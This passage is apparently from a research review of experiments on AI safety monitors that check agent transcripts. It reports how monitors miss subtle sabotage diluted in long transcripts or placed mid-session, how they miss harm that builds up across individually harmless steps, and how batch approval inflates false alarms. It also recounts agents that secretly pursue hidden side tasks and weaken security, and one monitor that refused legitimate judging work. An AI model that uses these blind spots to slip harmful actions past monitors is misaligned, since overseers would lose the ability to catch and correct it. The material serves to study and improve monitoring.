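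Martin and Roger built two tests. For the easier one, they took a real, innocent coding session and added an obviously harmful command, such as one that sent the user's data to an outside address. The harder test used transcripts from an existing benchmark, MonitorBench, in which an agent subtly weakens a system's security. They lengthened these transcripts by joining them to innocent sessions.

On the harder test, the three models missed the bad actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of innocent activity as when they read only the original transcripts. These ratios depend heavily on the monitor's initial miss rate. If a monitor's miss rate rises from 1% to 30%, the ratio is 30. If it rises from 40% to 80%, the ratio is only 2, though the catch rate falls by more percentage points. The obvious commands also became much harder to find in long transcripts, and none of the three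 models caught all of them.

The catch rate also depended on the position of the bad action, and was lowest when the action was in the middle of a transcript, with innocent text on both sides. With 500,000 tokens before the bad transcript and 100,000 after it, a model answering without extended reasoning had a catch rate of only 5%. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less. Chroma had found no notable effect of position in its test, perhaps because finding a sentence that answers a given question is easier than recognizing a harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones.

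Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of innocent transcripts, but they did not measure the rate precisely. They consider comparisons of one model across lengths more reliable than comparisons between models, since one model may have been more prone to flag transcripts in general. The same problem applies to some extent to comparisons within a model. If a monitor scores bad transcripts 3 standard deviations above good ones, as in the dilution model, it misses 17% of the bad ones at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 54% at a rate of 0.1%. A monitor that became less prone to flag long transcripts could therefore triple its misses while staying within the 2% limit and getting no worse at telling good from bad. This could explain some of the smaller ratios, though it is a less natural explanation for a catch rate of 5%.

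Each bad action took up only a short section of the transcript. Martin and Roger suspect that misbehavior spread over an entire session would be even harder to detect, but they did not test this. Newer models have replaced the three they used, so the size of the effect at the end of 2026 may be quite different.

### Reasoning, reminders and repeated checks

A monitor that misses a bad action in a long transcript but catches it in a short one can recognize the action. Martin and Roger tried several ways to get monitors to do so in long transcripts.

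Letting the monitor reason for longer before answering usually raised the catch rate. But Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger reasoning allowance, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it when the innocent text came before a subtle action.

They also followed every command in the transcript with a reminder to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped the monitors find obviously harmful commands, but not subtle harmful actions with 300,000 tokens of innocent text on each side. A reminder can refocus the monitor on its task, but the monitor still has to identify why an ordinary-looking change is dangerous.

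In repeated monitoring, the monitor reads the transcript up to a given action, gives a verdict, and later reads again from the start up to a more recent action, rather than reading the transcript once at the end. Each bad action is then near the end of the text in at least one reading. The monitor caught more bad actions when it checked more often, and checking at only a sample of the possible stopping points reduced the amount of text it had to read.

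Repeated checks can still take considerable computation. Checking an 800,000-token transcript once every 100,000 tokens means reading 3.6 million tokens, 4.5 times as many as a single reading, unless the system can reuse its earlier processing. Eight checks also give eight chances of a false alarm. If each had a 2% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, the monitor would wrongly flag about 15% of good transcripts. The real rate should be lower because each reading includes the text of all the earlier ones, but a fair comparison would still require the full set of checks to have the same overall false-alarm rate as a single check.

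Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, was less successful. Martin and Roger trained the older GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token transcripts with obvious harmful commands inserted. The model became much better at finding very similar commands, but its improvement on the subtle actions was not statistically significant. They also trained it to check invented company records, such as spending approvals, against a written policy. That helped slightly with the obvious commands but made the model worse on the subtle ones. These examples mostly taught the model to spot commands that looked out of place, though better training data might do more.

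### When harmless runs look suspicious

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite failure. Agents had to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed each friend, and pay them. A monitor read each run and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The researchers lengthened the runs to more than 50,000 tokens by adding email and file searches, and made matched pairs of bad and benign runs that differed only in the violation.

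They measured the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = average score of bad runs − average score of benign runs

The gap is the average suspicion score of bad runs minus that of benign runs, so averages of 4 and 2 give a gap of 2. A gap of zero means that the monitor gives both kinds of run the same average score. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors gave benign runs higher scores than bad ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the researchers examined most closely, the gap had fallen to about zero by 50,000 tokens.

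There were four kinds of violation, and length affected them differently. Longer transcripts narrowed the gap most for payments to an address slightly different from the one the user gave, and for forbidden payments split into several smaller ones. When the monitor had to connect a person's role to a name in a file, or check a payment against a restriction on which funds to use, its scores separated bad runs from benign ones poorly even in short transcripts. Added length therefore could not reduce its accuracy much in those cases.

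The added text also changed the transcripts' content. For the altered addresses, it made up 10% of transcripts of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens but 47% of those of 30,000 to 40,000, and the mix of tools the agent used shifted sharply at the same point. A monitor may have found the unusual stream of searches suspicious in itself. This explanation fits the split payments less well, because added text made up only 6% of even their longest transcripts. The length of those transcripts must have come mostly from the original runs.

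Some monitors gave no score. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any split-payment run of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it misread the task as a request to help launder money. It refused slightly less often on longer runs, so length did not cause the refusals.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose dividing the work between two models. One reads the whole transcript and extracts a neutral list of relevant facts, called a ledger, and the other judges only the ledger. With Sonnet 4.5, this restored a gap of over 1.5 for most kinds of violation in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the seven Claude models tested, gained little on the more complex kinds. The neutral wording also sometimes removed context that the second model needed to see why a set of facts was bad.

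The researchers also gave the ledger separate extraction instructions for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor looked for anything suspicious. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing what to look for, which a real operator often doesn't know in advance, rather than from giving the judge less to read.

### More misses and more false alarms

Martin and Roger's monitors missed bad actions in long transcripts, and Yang and colleagues' monitors rated harmless long transcripts as more suspicious. Both results can occur when monitors lose discrimination, the ability to score bad transcripts higher than good ones.

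Suppose again that a monitor's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that on short transcripts bad runs average 3 and good ones 0. The operator flags any run that scores above 2.05. In long transcripts the two averages move to within 1 of each other, which can happen because the scores of bad runs fall or because those of good runs rise:

| | Average, good runs | Average, bad runs | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | AUC |
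|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short transcripts | 0 | 3 | 2% | 83% | 0.98 |
| Long, bad runs score lower | 0 | 1 | 2% | 15% | 0.76 |
| Long, good runs score higher | 2 | 3 | 48% | 83% | 0.76 |

The monitor separates good runs from bad equally well whether the bad runs score lower or the good runs score higher, though it seems less sensitive in the first case and oversensitive in the second. If the operator in the second case raised the threshold until false alarms fell back to 2%, the catch rate would also be 15%.

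The experiments made different errors visible. Martin and Roger tuned their monitors to raise few false alarms, so monitors that got worse at telling bad runs from benign ones would mostly miss more bad runs. Yang and colleagues recorded the monitors' scores, which make it easy to see whether benign runs are scored higher. Han and colleagues found a similar shift toward rejecting nearly everything when a monitor had to judge more actions in one decision.

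The two sets of results may not share a single mechanism, since the models, tasks and instructions all differed, and Martin and Roger's yes-or-no verdicts cannot show how far apart the underlying scores were. The suspicion gap compares averages and ignores how widely the scores vary. A gap of 0.5 could mean near-perfect separation if every benign run scored almost the same, but very little separation if scores were spread across the whole scale. Tests that reported catch rates at a fixed, carefully measured false-alarm rate for each length would give clearer evidence.

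### How soon the alarm comes

Catching misbehavior at the end of a run may be too late to prevent the damage. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that judge each of an agent's steps before it takes effect. They used AI models to generate 9,429 runs of coding agents, based on 127 patterns of security incident, and marked the step where each bad run first went wrong.

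The main measure is the early intervention rate, which is the share of flagged bad runs in which the monitor's first flag falls on the first bad step or within the next three steps. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 bad runs, and the first flag falls in this window in 60 of those 80, the rate is 60/80, or 0.75. The 20 missed runs do not lower the rate. A flag before the first bad step does not count as a success, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

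The AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had an early intervention rate of 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 on runs of 9 to 14, and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. This looks like a clear decline in reliability, but the measure itself gets harder to satisfy as runs grow. A window of four steps covers most of a five-step run and only a fifth of a 20-step one. The researchers drew run lengths evenly from 3 to 20 steps and placed the first bad step at random, anywhere from the second step to the next to last. From those rules one can work out how a monitor would do if it flagged every run at a random step:

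| Steps in the run | AI judge | Flag at a random step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–8 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 9–14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 15–20 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The random monitor's rate fell faster than the judge's. Compared with chance, the judge's timing was no worse on the long runs than on the short ones.

The amount of text the judge had to read can't explain much of the decline either. The judge saw only the current step and the five before it, so it read about as much at step 20 as at step 7. More likely, the decline occurred because long runs usually contain more harmless steps before the first bad one, and the judge can raise the alarm too early at any of them. It wrongly flagged 36% of clean runs in this part of the study, so early alarms must have been common. Its rate also fell from 0.68 when the agent went wrong in the first quarter of a run to 0.49 when the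 agent went wrong in the last quarter, which is consistent with this explanation.

Felicia and colleagues varied how much history the judge could see:

| Steps shown before the current one | Early intervention rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 62% |
| All | 0.55 | 60% |

They conclude that early, irrelevant steps dilute the signal. Some history probably helps, but the evidence that too much history hurts is weak. Each rate is based on fewer than 400 detected runs, so a four-point difference could be due to chance, and the "all" setting never included more than 19 steps.

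Better evidence on this point may come from *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, which tested monitors in three environments. The monitors often did better when they saw less of an agent's reasoning and actions. More access gives a monitor more evidence but also more to read, and a monitor that handles the extra reading badly can become worse at detecting sabotage.

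The StepShield figures by length also come from a set of runs on which the judge did unusually badly. On a separate set of 216 runs built from new incident patterns, the same judge caught 95% of bad runs with 5.6% false alarms and had an early intervention rate of 0.89. StepShield describes the clean runs in the larger set as artificially hard for the judge. It remains unclear how timing changes with length for a monitor that rarely raises false alarms.

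### Monitors that hold steady

Longer transcripts do not make every monitor less reliable. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu placed the request for personal data in the middle of a session of tool calls and results, and varied the session's length from 2 to 64 turns. The contents of the surrounding turns were random, so they gave no clue to whether a leak had occurred.

Monitors that read only one session performed at chance at every transcript length, which is unavoidable when the leaks look plausible. Length affected performance only when the monitors also had a second run and the rule for comparing the two.

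Two of the seven models, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), lost up to 39 points of balanced accuracy as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short sessions did not predict which models would fail on long ones, so an operator would have to test a monitor at the session lengths it will handle in use.

The steady models had a narrow task, because the rule specified exactly which values to compare. This fits with the ledger's success. Monitors seem to handle long transcripts better when they are given something specific to look for, whereas those in Martin and Roger's tests had to check for almost any kind of harm.

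### What padding leaves out

Adding innocent text to a transcript tests one part of complexity, the amount a monitor has to read. In most of these experiments, the monitor could recognize the bad action without the rest of the transcript, so the results provide little evidence about how well monitors catch actions that are bad only because of much earlier ones.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated the effect of extra text from that of dependent steps in agents that carry out tasks. It compared ordinary runs with runs that had padded or compressed context, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In ordinary runs, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding made the agents less successful at every length, but their odds fell by about 33% per doubling, which was not significantly different from the decline in ordinary runs. Compression made the decline steeper,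 halving the odds with each doubling. The decline with length came from having to carry out many steps that depended on one another, rather than from the extra text.

Monitors, like agents, may become less accurate both as the text gets longer and as more of the steps in it depend on one another. A padding experiment would measure only the effect of length. The results of Yang and colleagues hint that dependencies have their own effect, because violations that required connecting a role to a name or a payment to a restriction were hard to detect even in short transcripts. But checking a chain of steps is different from carrying it out, so an experiment on agents can't establish how much dependencies affect monitors.

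Harmless filler may also distract a monitor less than the ordinary steps of a long, difficult task would. In Martin and Roger's harder test, the added sessions were unrelated to the one containing the bad action. A real session is more likely to contain legitimate actions that closely resemble the bad one, such as dozens of earlier changes to the same security settings. Chroma's results with distractors suggest that such actions would make the bad one harder to spot than unrelated text does.

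However, a longer transcript can also contain more evidence. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* had a monitor read the reasoning of models set to different levels of effort, and scored the monitor by multiplying its catch rate by the share of good runs it correctly passed. The score tended to rise as the reasoning grew longer, probably because models reveal more of what they intend when they write out more of their reasoning. Padding experiments can't show this benefit because the added text is deliberately unrelated to what the agent did wrong.

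## Experiments that vary how much a monitor judges at once

A monitor that approves an agent's actions in advance can approve them one at a time or in batches. Han and colleagues tested six AI monitors and found that all of them judged much better when given one or two actions at a time than when given eight, mainly because a monitor approving a batch in advance can't see the results of the earlier actions in it. Batches do require fewer decisions, and they might help a monitor notice conflicts between planned actions.

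### Two plans that differ in one action

Han and colleagues took correct plans from two existing tests of agents, one in which the agent handles customer service for an online shop and another, AppWorld, in which it works across several apps. In each plan, they replaced one action that changes data, such as exchanging an item, with a wrong one. Each good plan was thus paired with a bad plan that differed only in that action.

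Suppose a customer wants to exchange a desk lamp for a brighter model. The agent spends seven steps looking up the customer, the order and the available lamps, and then makes the exchange. In the good plan it chooses the brighter model, and in the bad plan it chooses another lamp that is in stock but that the customer didn't ask for. The shop's software would accept either exchange, so the monitor has to compare the choice with the request and the product list. The lamp example is invented, but half of the planted errors in the shop were of this kind.

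The monitor judged each plan with review units of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 actions, each unit ending with the exchange. When the unit is one action, the agent has done all seven lookups and the monitor can read their results. When it is three, the last two lookups are still only planned, so the monitor can see that the agent intends to look up the lamps but not the list the shop would return. When it is eight, the monitor has no results because none of the lookups has happened.

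The monitor judged the two plans in separate calls, so it never saw them together. The researchers told it to reject a plan only for a specific fault it could name, and never just because a lookup had not happened yet. They also registered their analysis in advance, including how large a change would count as a rise or a decline, so they could not choose an interpretation after seeing the results.

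### Results for one to eight actions

Informedness peaked at one or two actions for all six monitors in both settings. These are the shop results for Llama-3.3-70B, the study's main monitor, and Claude Opus 4.8, which did best on single actions:

| Actions judged | Llama: catch rate | Llama: false alarms | Llama: informedness | Claude: catch rate | Claude: false alarms | Claude: informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
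| 1 | 77% | 42% | 0.346 | 99% | 3% | 0.953 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 0.602 | 100% | 19% | 0.806 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.347 | 100% | 32% | 0.677 |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 0.108 | 100% | 74% | 0.258 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 0.035 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Catch rates were highest when the monitors judged eight actions at once, the largest unit, but at that size Llama also rejected 29 of the 31 good plans and Claude rejected all of them. Claude was therefore no more useful at eight actions than a rule that rejects everything, although it was nearly perfect on single actions.

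Judging one action at a time wasn't always best. Llama sometimes reported faults that weren't there. In one case it rejected an exchange, claiming that some items' specifications didn't match, although the requested and proposed lists were identical. It made fewer such mistakes when it also saw the previous step.

The decline was smaller in AppWorld, where Claude fell from 0.658 at one action to 0.289 at eight, and Llama from 0.501 to 0.185.

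Han and colleagues also asked the monitors for a probability of error, to see whether they had only become more likely to reject plans. In the shop, as plans grew from two to eight actions, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.79 for Claude and from 0.81 to 0.61 for Llama, so both got worse at telling bad plans from good ones. In AppWorld, the AUC showed no clear change over the same range for five of the six monitors. An operator there could recover some of the loss by raising the threshold for rejection, though only a small part of it for most of the monitors tested this way.

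There are only 31 good shop plans, so each one moves the false-alarm rate by about 3 points, and the exact position of each peak is uncertain. The decline is much clearer. Llama's drop of 0.567 between two and eight actions has a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.73.

The main test may overstate how well monitors judge large units, because the error always came last. When the researchers made it the fourth of eight actions, the catch rate of the smallest monitor, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 100% to 24%. Monitors approve every action before the first one they object to, so the error probably got through when the monitor objected to a later action instead.

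### Why good plans looked bad

Llama's explanation for rejecting one correct exchange changed with the number of actions it judged at once. With two actions, the explanation was that the customer had not asked for the item, which was false. With five, it was that the order "has not been observed yet", although Llama's instructions stated that the steps in the batch had not run. Its explanations changed in the same way for nine of the 31 good plans.

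To test whether the missing results caused the false alarms, Han and colleagues ran the correct plans and gave Llama the results of every step except the one it was judging. As a control, they added meaningless filler instead. At eight actions in the shop, Llama scored:

| Material added | Catch rate | False alarms | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 0.035 |
| Filler | 100% | 97% | 0.032 |
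| Actual results | 78% | 29% | 0.490 |

The catch rate fell when the results were supplied, because without them Llama had caught many bad plans only by rejecting almost everything. With results supplied, its informedness at eight actions was still below the 0.599 it reached at two, so missing results explain most of the decline but not all of it. In AppWorld, supplying the results raised informedness at eight actions from 0.185 to 0.349. About 44% of the results there were empty, so there was less missing information to restore.

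The larger units also gave the monitor less to read. The median prompt in the shop shrank from 4,927 tokens when the monitor judged one action at a time to 3,264 when it judged eight, because prompts include results for completed steps but not for planned ones. Context rot, the loss of accuracy as prompts get longer, therefore can't explain the decline. The experiment is good evidence about approving plans in batches, but it provides little evidence about reviewing long histories, where the monitor has the results of every step.

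More reasoning did not make up for the missing results. Extended reasoning raised the informedness of another model, Qwen3-32B, in the shop from 0.516 to 0.725 on single actions, but it stayed near zero on eight. Having a model predict the results helped at five actions, but at eight it helped no more than filler did, because the predictions got much less accurate further into the plan.

Training worked better. Qwen2.5-14B had an informedness of zero at eight actions, but a version trained on units of every length reached 0.625 on tasks it had not seen, still without being shown the results, so the untrained monitors must have overreacted to the missing results to some extent. But the same procedure generated the errors for training and testing, so the trained version may have learned what planted errors look like. A version trained only on units of one and two actions scored 0.040 at eight.

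### Plans that agents drafted themselves

Real false-alarm rates may be much lower than these. Han and colleagues also had an agent draft its next eight steps after all the earlier steps had run. Llama rejected 28% of the correct drafts, compared with 94% of the good plans in the main experiment.

However, the drafts were probably easier to approve because agents tend to put lookups first. Only about 0.5% of the eligible eight-step drafts ended in an action that changed data. When the researchers added the original data-changing action to the end of an agent's drafted lookups, Llama again rejected 12 of 13 good plans. Batches made up mostly of lookups may be fairly safe to approve together, but a monitor needs to see the lookup results before approving a purchase or refund at the end of a batch.

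### What larger units save

Each call to a monitor has a fixed cost, because the monitor has to read its instructions and the agent's goal again. Han and colleagues estimated this at 655 tokens, plus 135 for each action judged. For a unit of L actions,

tokens per action = 655/L + 135

This gives 790 tokens per action when the monitor judges one action at a time, 463 when it judges two and 217 when it judges eight. Going from two to eight saves 246 tokens per action, but it lowered Llama's informedness in the shop by 0.567. Dividing the saving by that loss gives 433, so judging eight at once is worthwhile only if the operator would spend less than 433 tokens per action to replace a useless monitor with a perfect one.

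This calculation leaves out the tokens wasted when the monitor stops good work. A call that judges eight actions uses 1,735 tokens, but if it approves only 2 of 31 good plans, the operator uses about 26,900 tokens for each good task that gets through. The researchers estimate about 5,200 tokens for two-action units and 18,200 for single actions, where Llama's false alarms stop many tasks. On the agents' own drafts, where false-alarm rates are lower, the order reverses, and one call for all eight actions uses the fewest tokens, about 2,400. An operator would have to measure false alarms on its own agents' plans to know which case applies.

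Small units also remained best when the two kinds of error were weighted differently, as long as the weight on false alarms was at least 0.41, which it usually will be when bad actions are rare. Below 0.41, large units sometimes scored higher, but they were barely better than rejecting every plan without reading it.

The monitor can also approve only some of the actions it reads. In another version of the shop test, Llama gave a separate verdict on each of eight planned actions. The agent could carry out the actions before the first rejected one, then plan again using their results. This let through 52% of the good steps, compared with 6% when one rejection blocked the whole batch. Both policies let through 1.5% of wrong final actions.

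### Many small judgments

False alarms add up over a task when a monitor reviews actions one at a time. At Claude's 3% rate for single actions, eight independent reviews would interrupt 23% of good tasks, far fewer than the 100% it rejected when it reviewed all eight actions together. At Llama's 42% rate, they would interrupt 99%, slightly more than its batch review did. If Llama reviewed the actions two at a time, it would interrupt 58%. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume every action is as hard to approve as an exchange, but they show why the best unit depends on the monitor.

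Monitors did slightly worse in one study when they judged smaller units. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models check 237 solutions that other models had written to very hard physics questions. The monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 63.7% when they read a whole solution, and 61.4% when they judged each step without seeing the later ones and any objection counted against the whole solution. They also identified the first false step less often when judging step by step, in 20% of flawed solutions instead of 26%.

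The extra chances for a false alarm don't seem to explain the difference. The reported figures imply that the monitors wrongly flagged about 35% of sound solutions either way, but missed more errors when they went step by step. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that monitors use a solution's conclusion as a clue, which isn't available to them until they reach it. Smaller units gave the monitor less information here, but more in the shop experiment.

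*Control OSWorld* (2026) reports a similar problem with monitors of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Monitors that scored each step did worse than those that scored the whole run, largely because they had little context for judging the first steps.

### When less material helps

Still, *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that monitors often did better with less material, and it tested a method based on this finding. The method, extract-and-evaluate monitoring, works like Yang and colleagues' ledger, except that the first model passes the second relevant excerpts from the trajectory instead of a list of facts. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, its detection rate on a set of sabotaged coding tasks was 16.8 percentage points higher than the next-best method's. In other settings it did better than the alternatives or about as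 well. Monitors that had to score longer reasoning gained more from the filtering.

The research group Aether had described the method in an earlier post. The idea came from the transcripts of a previous study, in which agents solved short Python problems while secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor had to give a suspicion score and quote at least five passages to support it. It often quoted incriminating passages but then gave a very low score.

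Aether gave those quotes and the coding problem to a second monitor that did not see the rest of the transcript. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this raised the catch rate by 12.0 percentage points over the best earlier monitor. The gain was 18.2 points on the subtle tasks and essentially zero on the obvious ones. Asking a single monitor to give its quotes before its score made no significant difference, so the improvement seems to come from using a separate judge. One possible reason is that the first monitor treated the agent's second task as part of the agent's legitimate instructions.

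The agents' output averaged only about 3,500 to 7,800 tokens, depending on the model. At that length, the monitor could find the important passages and still judge them badly. Using a better judge, the larger GPT-4.1, to score the quotes therefore raised the overall gain to 27.3 points. An operator could use a cheap model to read everything and an expensive one to judge only the excerpts.

The second monitor can't use a passage that the first one leaves out. Aether found that these omissions were the main cause of the remaining misses on two kinds of hidden task that looked much like ordinary coding. Extraction fixes the problem of a monitor misjudging evidence it has found, but it may not help when the monitor doesn't recognize the evidence.

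### Evidence that only appears across steps

The risk is greater when no single passage is suspicious. Suppose an agent reads a file of customer records at step 12 and uploads a file with a harmless name at step 300. The upload is harmful only if the file contains those records. An extractor would have to keep step 12 when nothing yet connected it to step 300. *PASTABench* (2026) points to a similar weakness in existing safety monitors, which typically judge each decision independently and so have difficulty detecting risks that build up over individually harmless actions.

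*G-CARB* (2026) works out the cost of missing context. If a monitor gives a harmful upload and a harmless one the same score, it has to block both at the same rate. Let p be the share of such uploads that are harmful and α the share of all cases in which the operator will tolerate harm. The monitor must then block at least

1 − α/p

of the harmless uploads. If half of them are harmful and the operator tolerates harm in 5% of cases, it has to block at least 90% of the harmless ones. No choice of threshold avoids this, though seeing step 12 might.

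A monitor can judge a small unit of work while still seeing what came before it. In the shop experiment, a monitor judging a single exchange could read the customer's request and every completed step with its result. Some history probably also helped the monitor that Felicia and colleagues tested. Code reviewers face a similar choice when they split a large change into small ones, since each part may depend on the others.

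Han and colleagues tried to test errors that span several actions. They built 100 bad plans, each with two wrong actions one, two or four steps apart, where the first did no harm alone. They predicted that the catch rate would jump once the unit was large enough to include both actions. But the second action was harmful by itself in every plan, and the monitors already caught all 100 plans before the unit included both, so the catch rate could not rise. Small units again had higher informedness, but the test could not show how well they work when each action is harmless on its own.

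## Tests of AI monitors on recorded agent runs

AI monitors do poorly on mistakes that agents made on their own, especially at finding the step where things first went wrong. They are more accurate on the shortest runs, but accuracy doesn't fall steadily among the longer ones. The tests also haven't separated the effect of length from the effects of other differences between tasks. The evidence is somewhat clearer that monitors do worse when the agent is more capable than they are.

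### Finding the first mistake

Traverse, a benchmark released in September 2026, contains 1,423 agent runs in which people marked the first mistake, if there was one. The runs cover software (fixing reported bugs in real programs), computer use (working in a Linux terminal), and science (analyzing biological data). A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at that point and contributed to a wrong result.

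Six general-purpose AI models read the runs and either named the step of the first mistake or answered that there was none. For the failed runs, the results were:

| | Software | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 306 | 541 | 38 |
| Average steps in a failed run | 28 | 35 | 12 |
| Best model, exact step | 26.8% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Worst model, exact step | 7.2% | 22.7% | 36.8% |

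Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software, and GPT-5.5 did best on the other two. The models often named a step close to the correct one. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of failed software runs and a step within three of it in 48.7%.

A low score can mean that the model named the wrong step or that it found no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 7.2%, marked about two-thirds of the failed software runs as free of mistakes. When it flagged a failed run, it named the right step 23% of the time, not far below GPT-5.5's 27%.

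These models are no longer the newest, but AI monitors have had trouble locating errors for some time. The best model tested on *TRAIL*, a set of 148 runs with 841 labeled errors released in May 2025, scored 11%. That score isn't directly comparable with the Traverse scores, because the TRAIL runs average nearly six labeled errors each.

### Telling failed runs from good ones

A model that names the right step has also detected the failure, so detection can't be harder than localization on this test. Traverse scores detection by F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged runs that really are bad:

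F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The best F1 scores were 69.9% on software, 88.2% on computer use and 80.0% on science. By this measure, the models appear much better at judging computer use than software.

However, F1 depends on how many of the runs are bad. In the computer-use set, 75% of the runs had failed. A rule that flagged every run would have a precision of 75% and a catch rate of 100%, for an F1 of 86%, only about two points below the best model. The published precision and catch rates, together with the number of runs, also imply the false-alarm rates:

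| | Catch rate | False alarms | F1 | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 70% | 0.27 |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 43% | 0.15 |
| Software: flag everything | 100% | 100% | 68% | 0 |
| Computer use: GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 87% | 0.18 |
| Computer use: Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 51% | 88% | 0.41 |
| Computer use: flag everything | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0 |
| Science: GPT-5.5 | 79% | 11% | 80% | 0.68 |
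| Science: Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 0% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Science: flag everything | 100% | 100% | 54% | 0 |

GPT-5.5 had a much higher F1 on computer use than on software, although it was worse at telling failed runs from good ones on computer use. Averaged over all six models, informedness was 0.23 on software, 0.27 on computer use and 0.56 on science. The large F1 gap between software and computer use therefore comes mostly from their different shares of failed runs. The models were clearly better on the short science runs, though there were only 102.

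### How mistakes follow one another

Mistakes in agents' runs tend to cluster. In the software runs behind Traverse, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

The Traverse paper concludes that errors cascade, with one mistake leading to others. This probably happens, but the figures above don't establish it, because errors would also cluster if some runs were much harder than others. Suppose that agents get 1% of steps wrong in nine out of ten runs and 50% wrong in the tenth, and that no mistake affects the next step. Then 3.6% of steps after a correct step would be wrong, compared with 43% of steps after a wrong one, which is very close to the software figures.

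Better evidence comes from AI models that read the failed runs and classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. They classified 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new, but only 39% of those in the last third. In 69.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never recovered. It rarely noticed the mistake unless the environment returned an error message.

Cascades should make a failed run easier to detect, since each further mistake gives the monitor another chance to notice. They may also make the first mistake harder to locate, because a later, more obvious error can look like the origin. The end of a run is often little help, since the last step looked correct on its own in about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs.

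About 43% of the runs that failed their task had no decisive first mistake but went wrong gradually through several weak decisions. A test that requires monitors to identify the single step where a run went wrong either excludes these runs or forces an arbitrary answer.

### Testing the claim about length

The Traverse researchers argue that the length of a run, rather than the kind of task, makes the first mistake hard to locate. They point out that the models did much better on the short science runs than on the long software runs, and that the models' answers were further from the step where the first mistake occurred in the longer runs.

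The comparison between software and computer use doesn't fit this explanation well. All six models located the first mistake more often in the computer-use runs, even though those runs were slightly longer, averaging 34 steps compared with 32 for software when good runs are included.

The number of steps between the guess and the actual mistake is also a poor measure for comparing runs of different lengths. If both fell at random, they would be about a third of the run apart on average, so doubling the length of the run would double the distance. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 1.5 steps in science, 6.7 in computer use and 6.9 in software, which is 13%, 19% and 25% of the average failed run. As a share of run length, the error is still smallest in science, but it is largest in software, even though the computer-use runs are longer on average.

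The chance of randomly guessing the exact step falls as runs get longer, from 10% in a run of 10 steps to 4% in a run of 23. This effect is too small to explain the whole difference between science and software, but a fair test of length would have to account for it.

The best evidence would come from comparing short and long runs within each kind of task. The researchers say they did this and found the largest errors on the longest runs, but the September version of their paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. If "largest" refers to distance in steps, the result would be expected even from random guesses.

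The number of steps before the first mistake might matter more than the total number of steps. The median first mistake came at about step 3 in science, step 7 in computer use and step 14 in software, which matches the order of the best models' scores. A monitor can object too early at any step before the first mistake, as the AI judge in StepShield probably did. But with only three kinds of task, many other differences between them could produce the same order.

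### Much longer runs

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested localization on 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The task was to find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly lodging prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the budget but left the lodging price wrong. Half the runs continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error.

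With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs. The five methods scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on an older benchmark whose runs averaged 22 steps. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two benchmarks also differ in tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of length.

They also grouped their own runs by length. Every method did worse in every longer group than in the shortest one, but accuracy did not keep falling as runs got longer. The accuracy of the researchers' own method rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. The groups contained different mixtures of tasks, and the researchers decline to treat length as the cause.

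Results were also mixed within a single kind of task. On travel planning and another benchmark of everyday tasks, all six methods did worse on the runs with the most text than on those with the least, but accuracy did not consistently fall as more steps followed the decisive error.

Their method works somewhat like the ledger and extraction methods tested in experiments. A model summarizes segments of the run and picks out suspicious steps. The method then retrieves the original text of those steps. It also retrieves earlier instructions from one agent to another, so the model can check whether the error was already in the instruction. The method raised accuracy from 13.2% to 24.1%.

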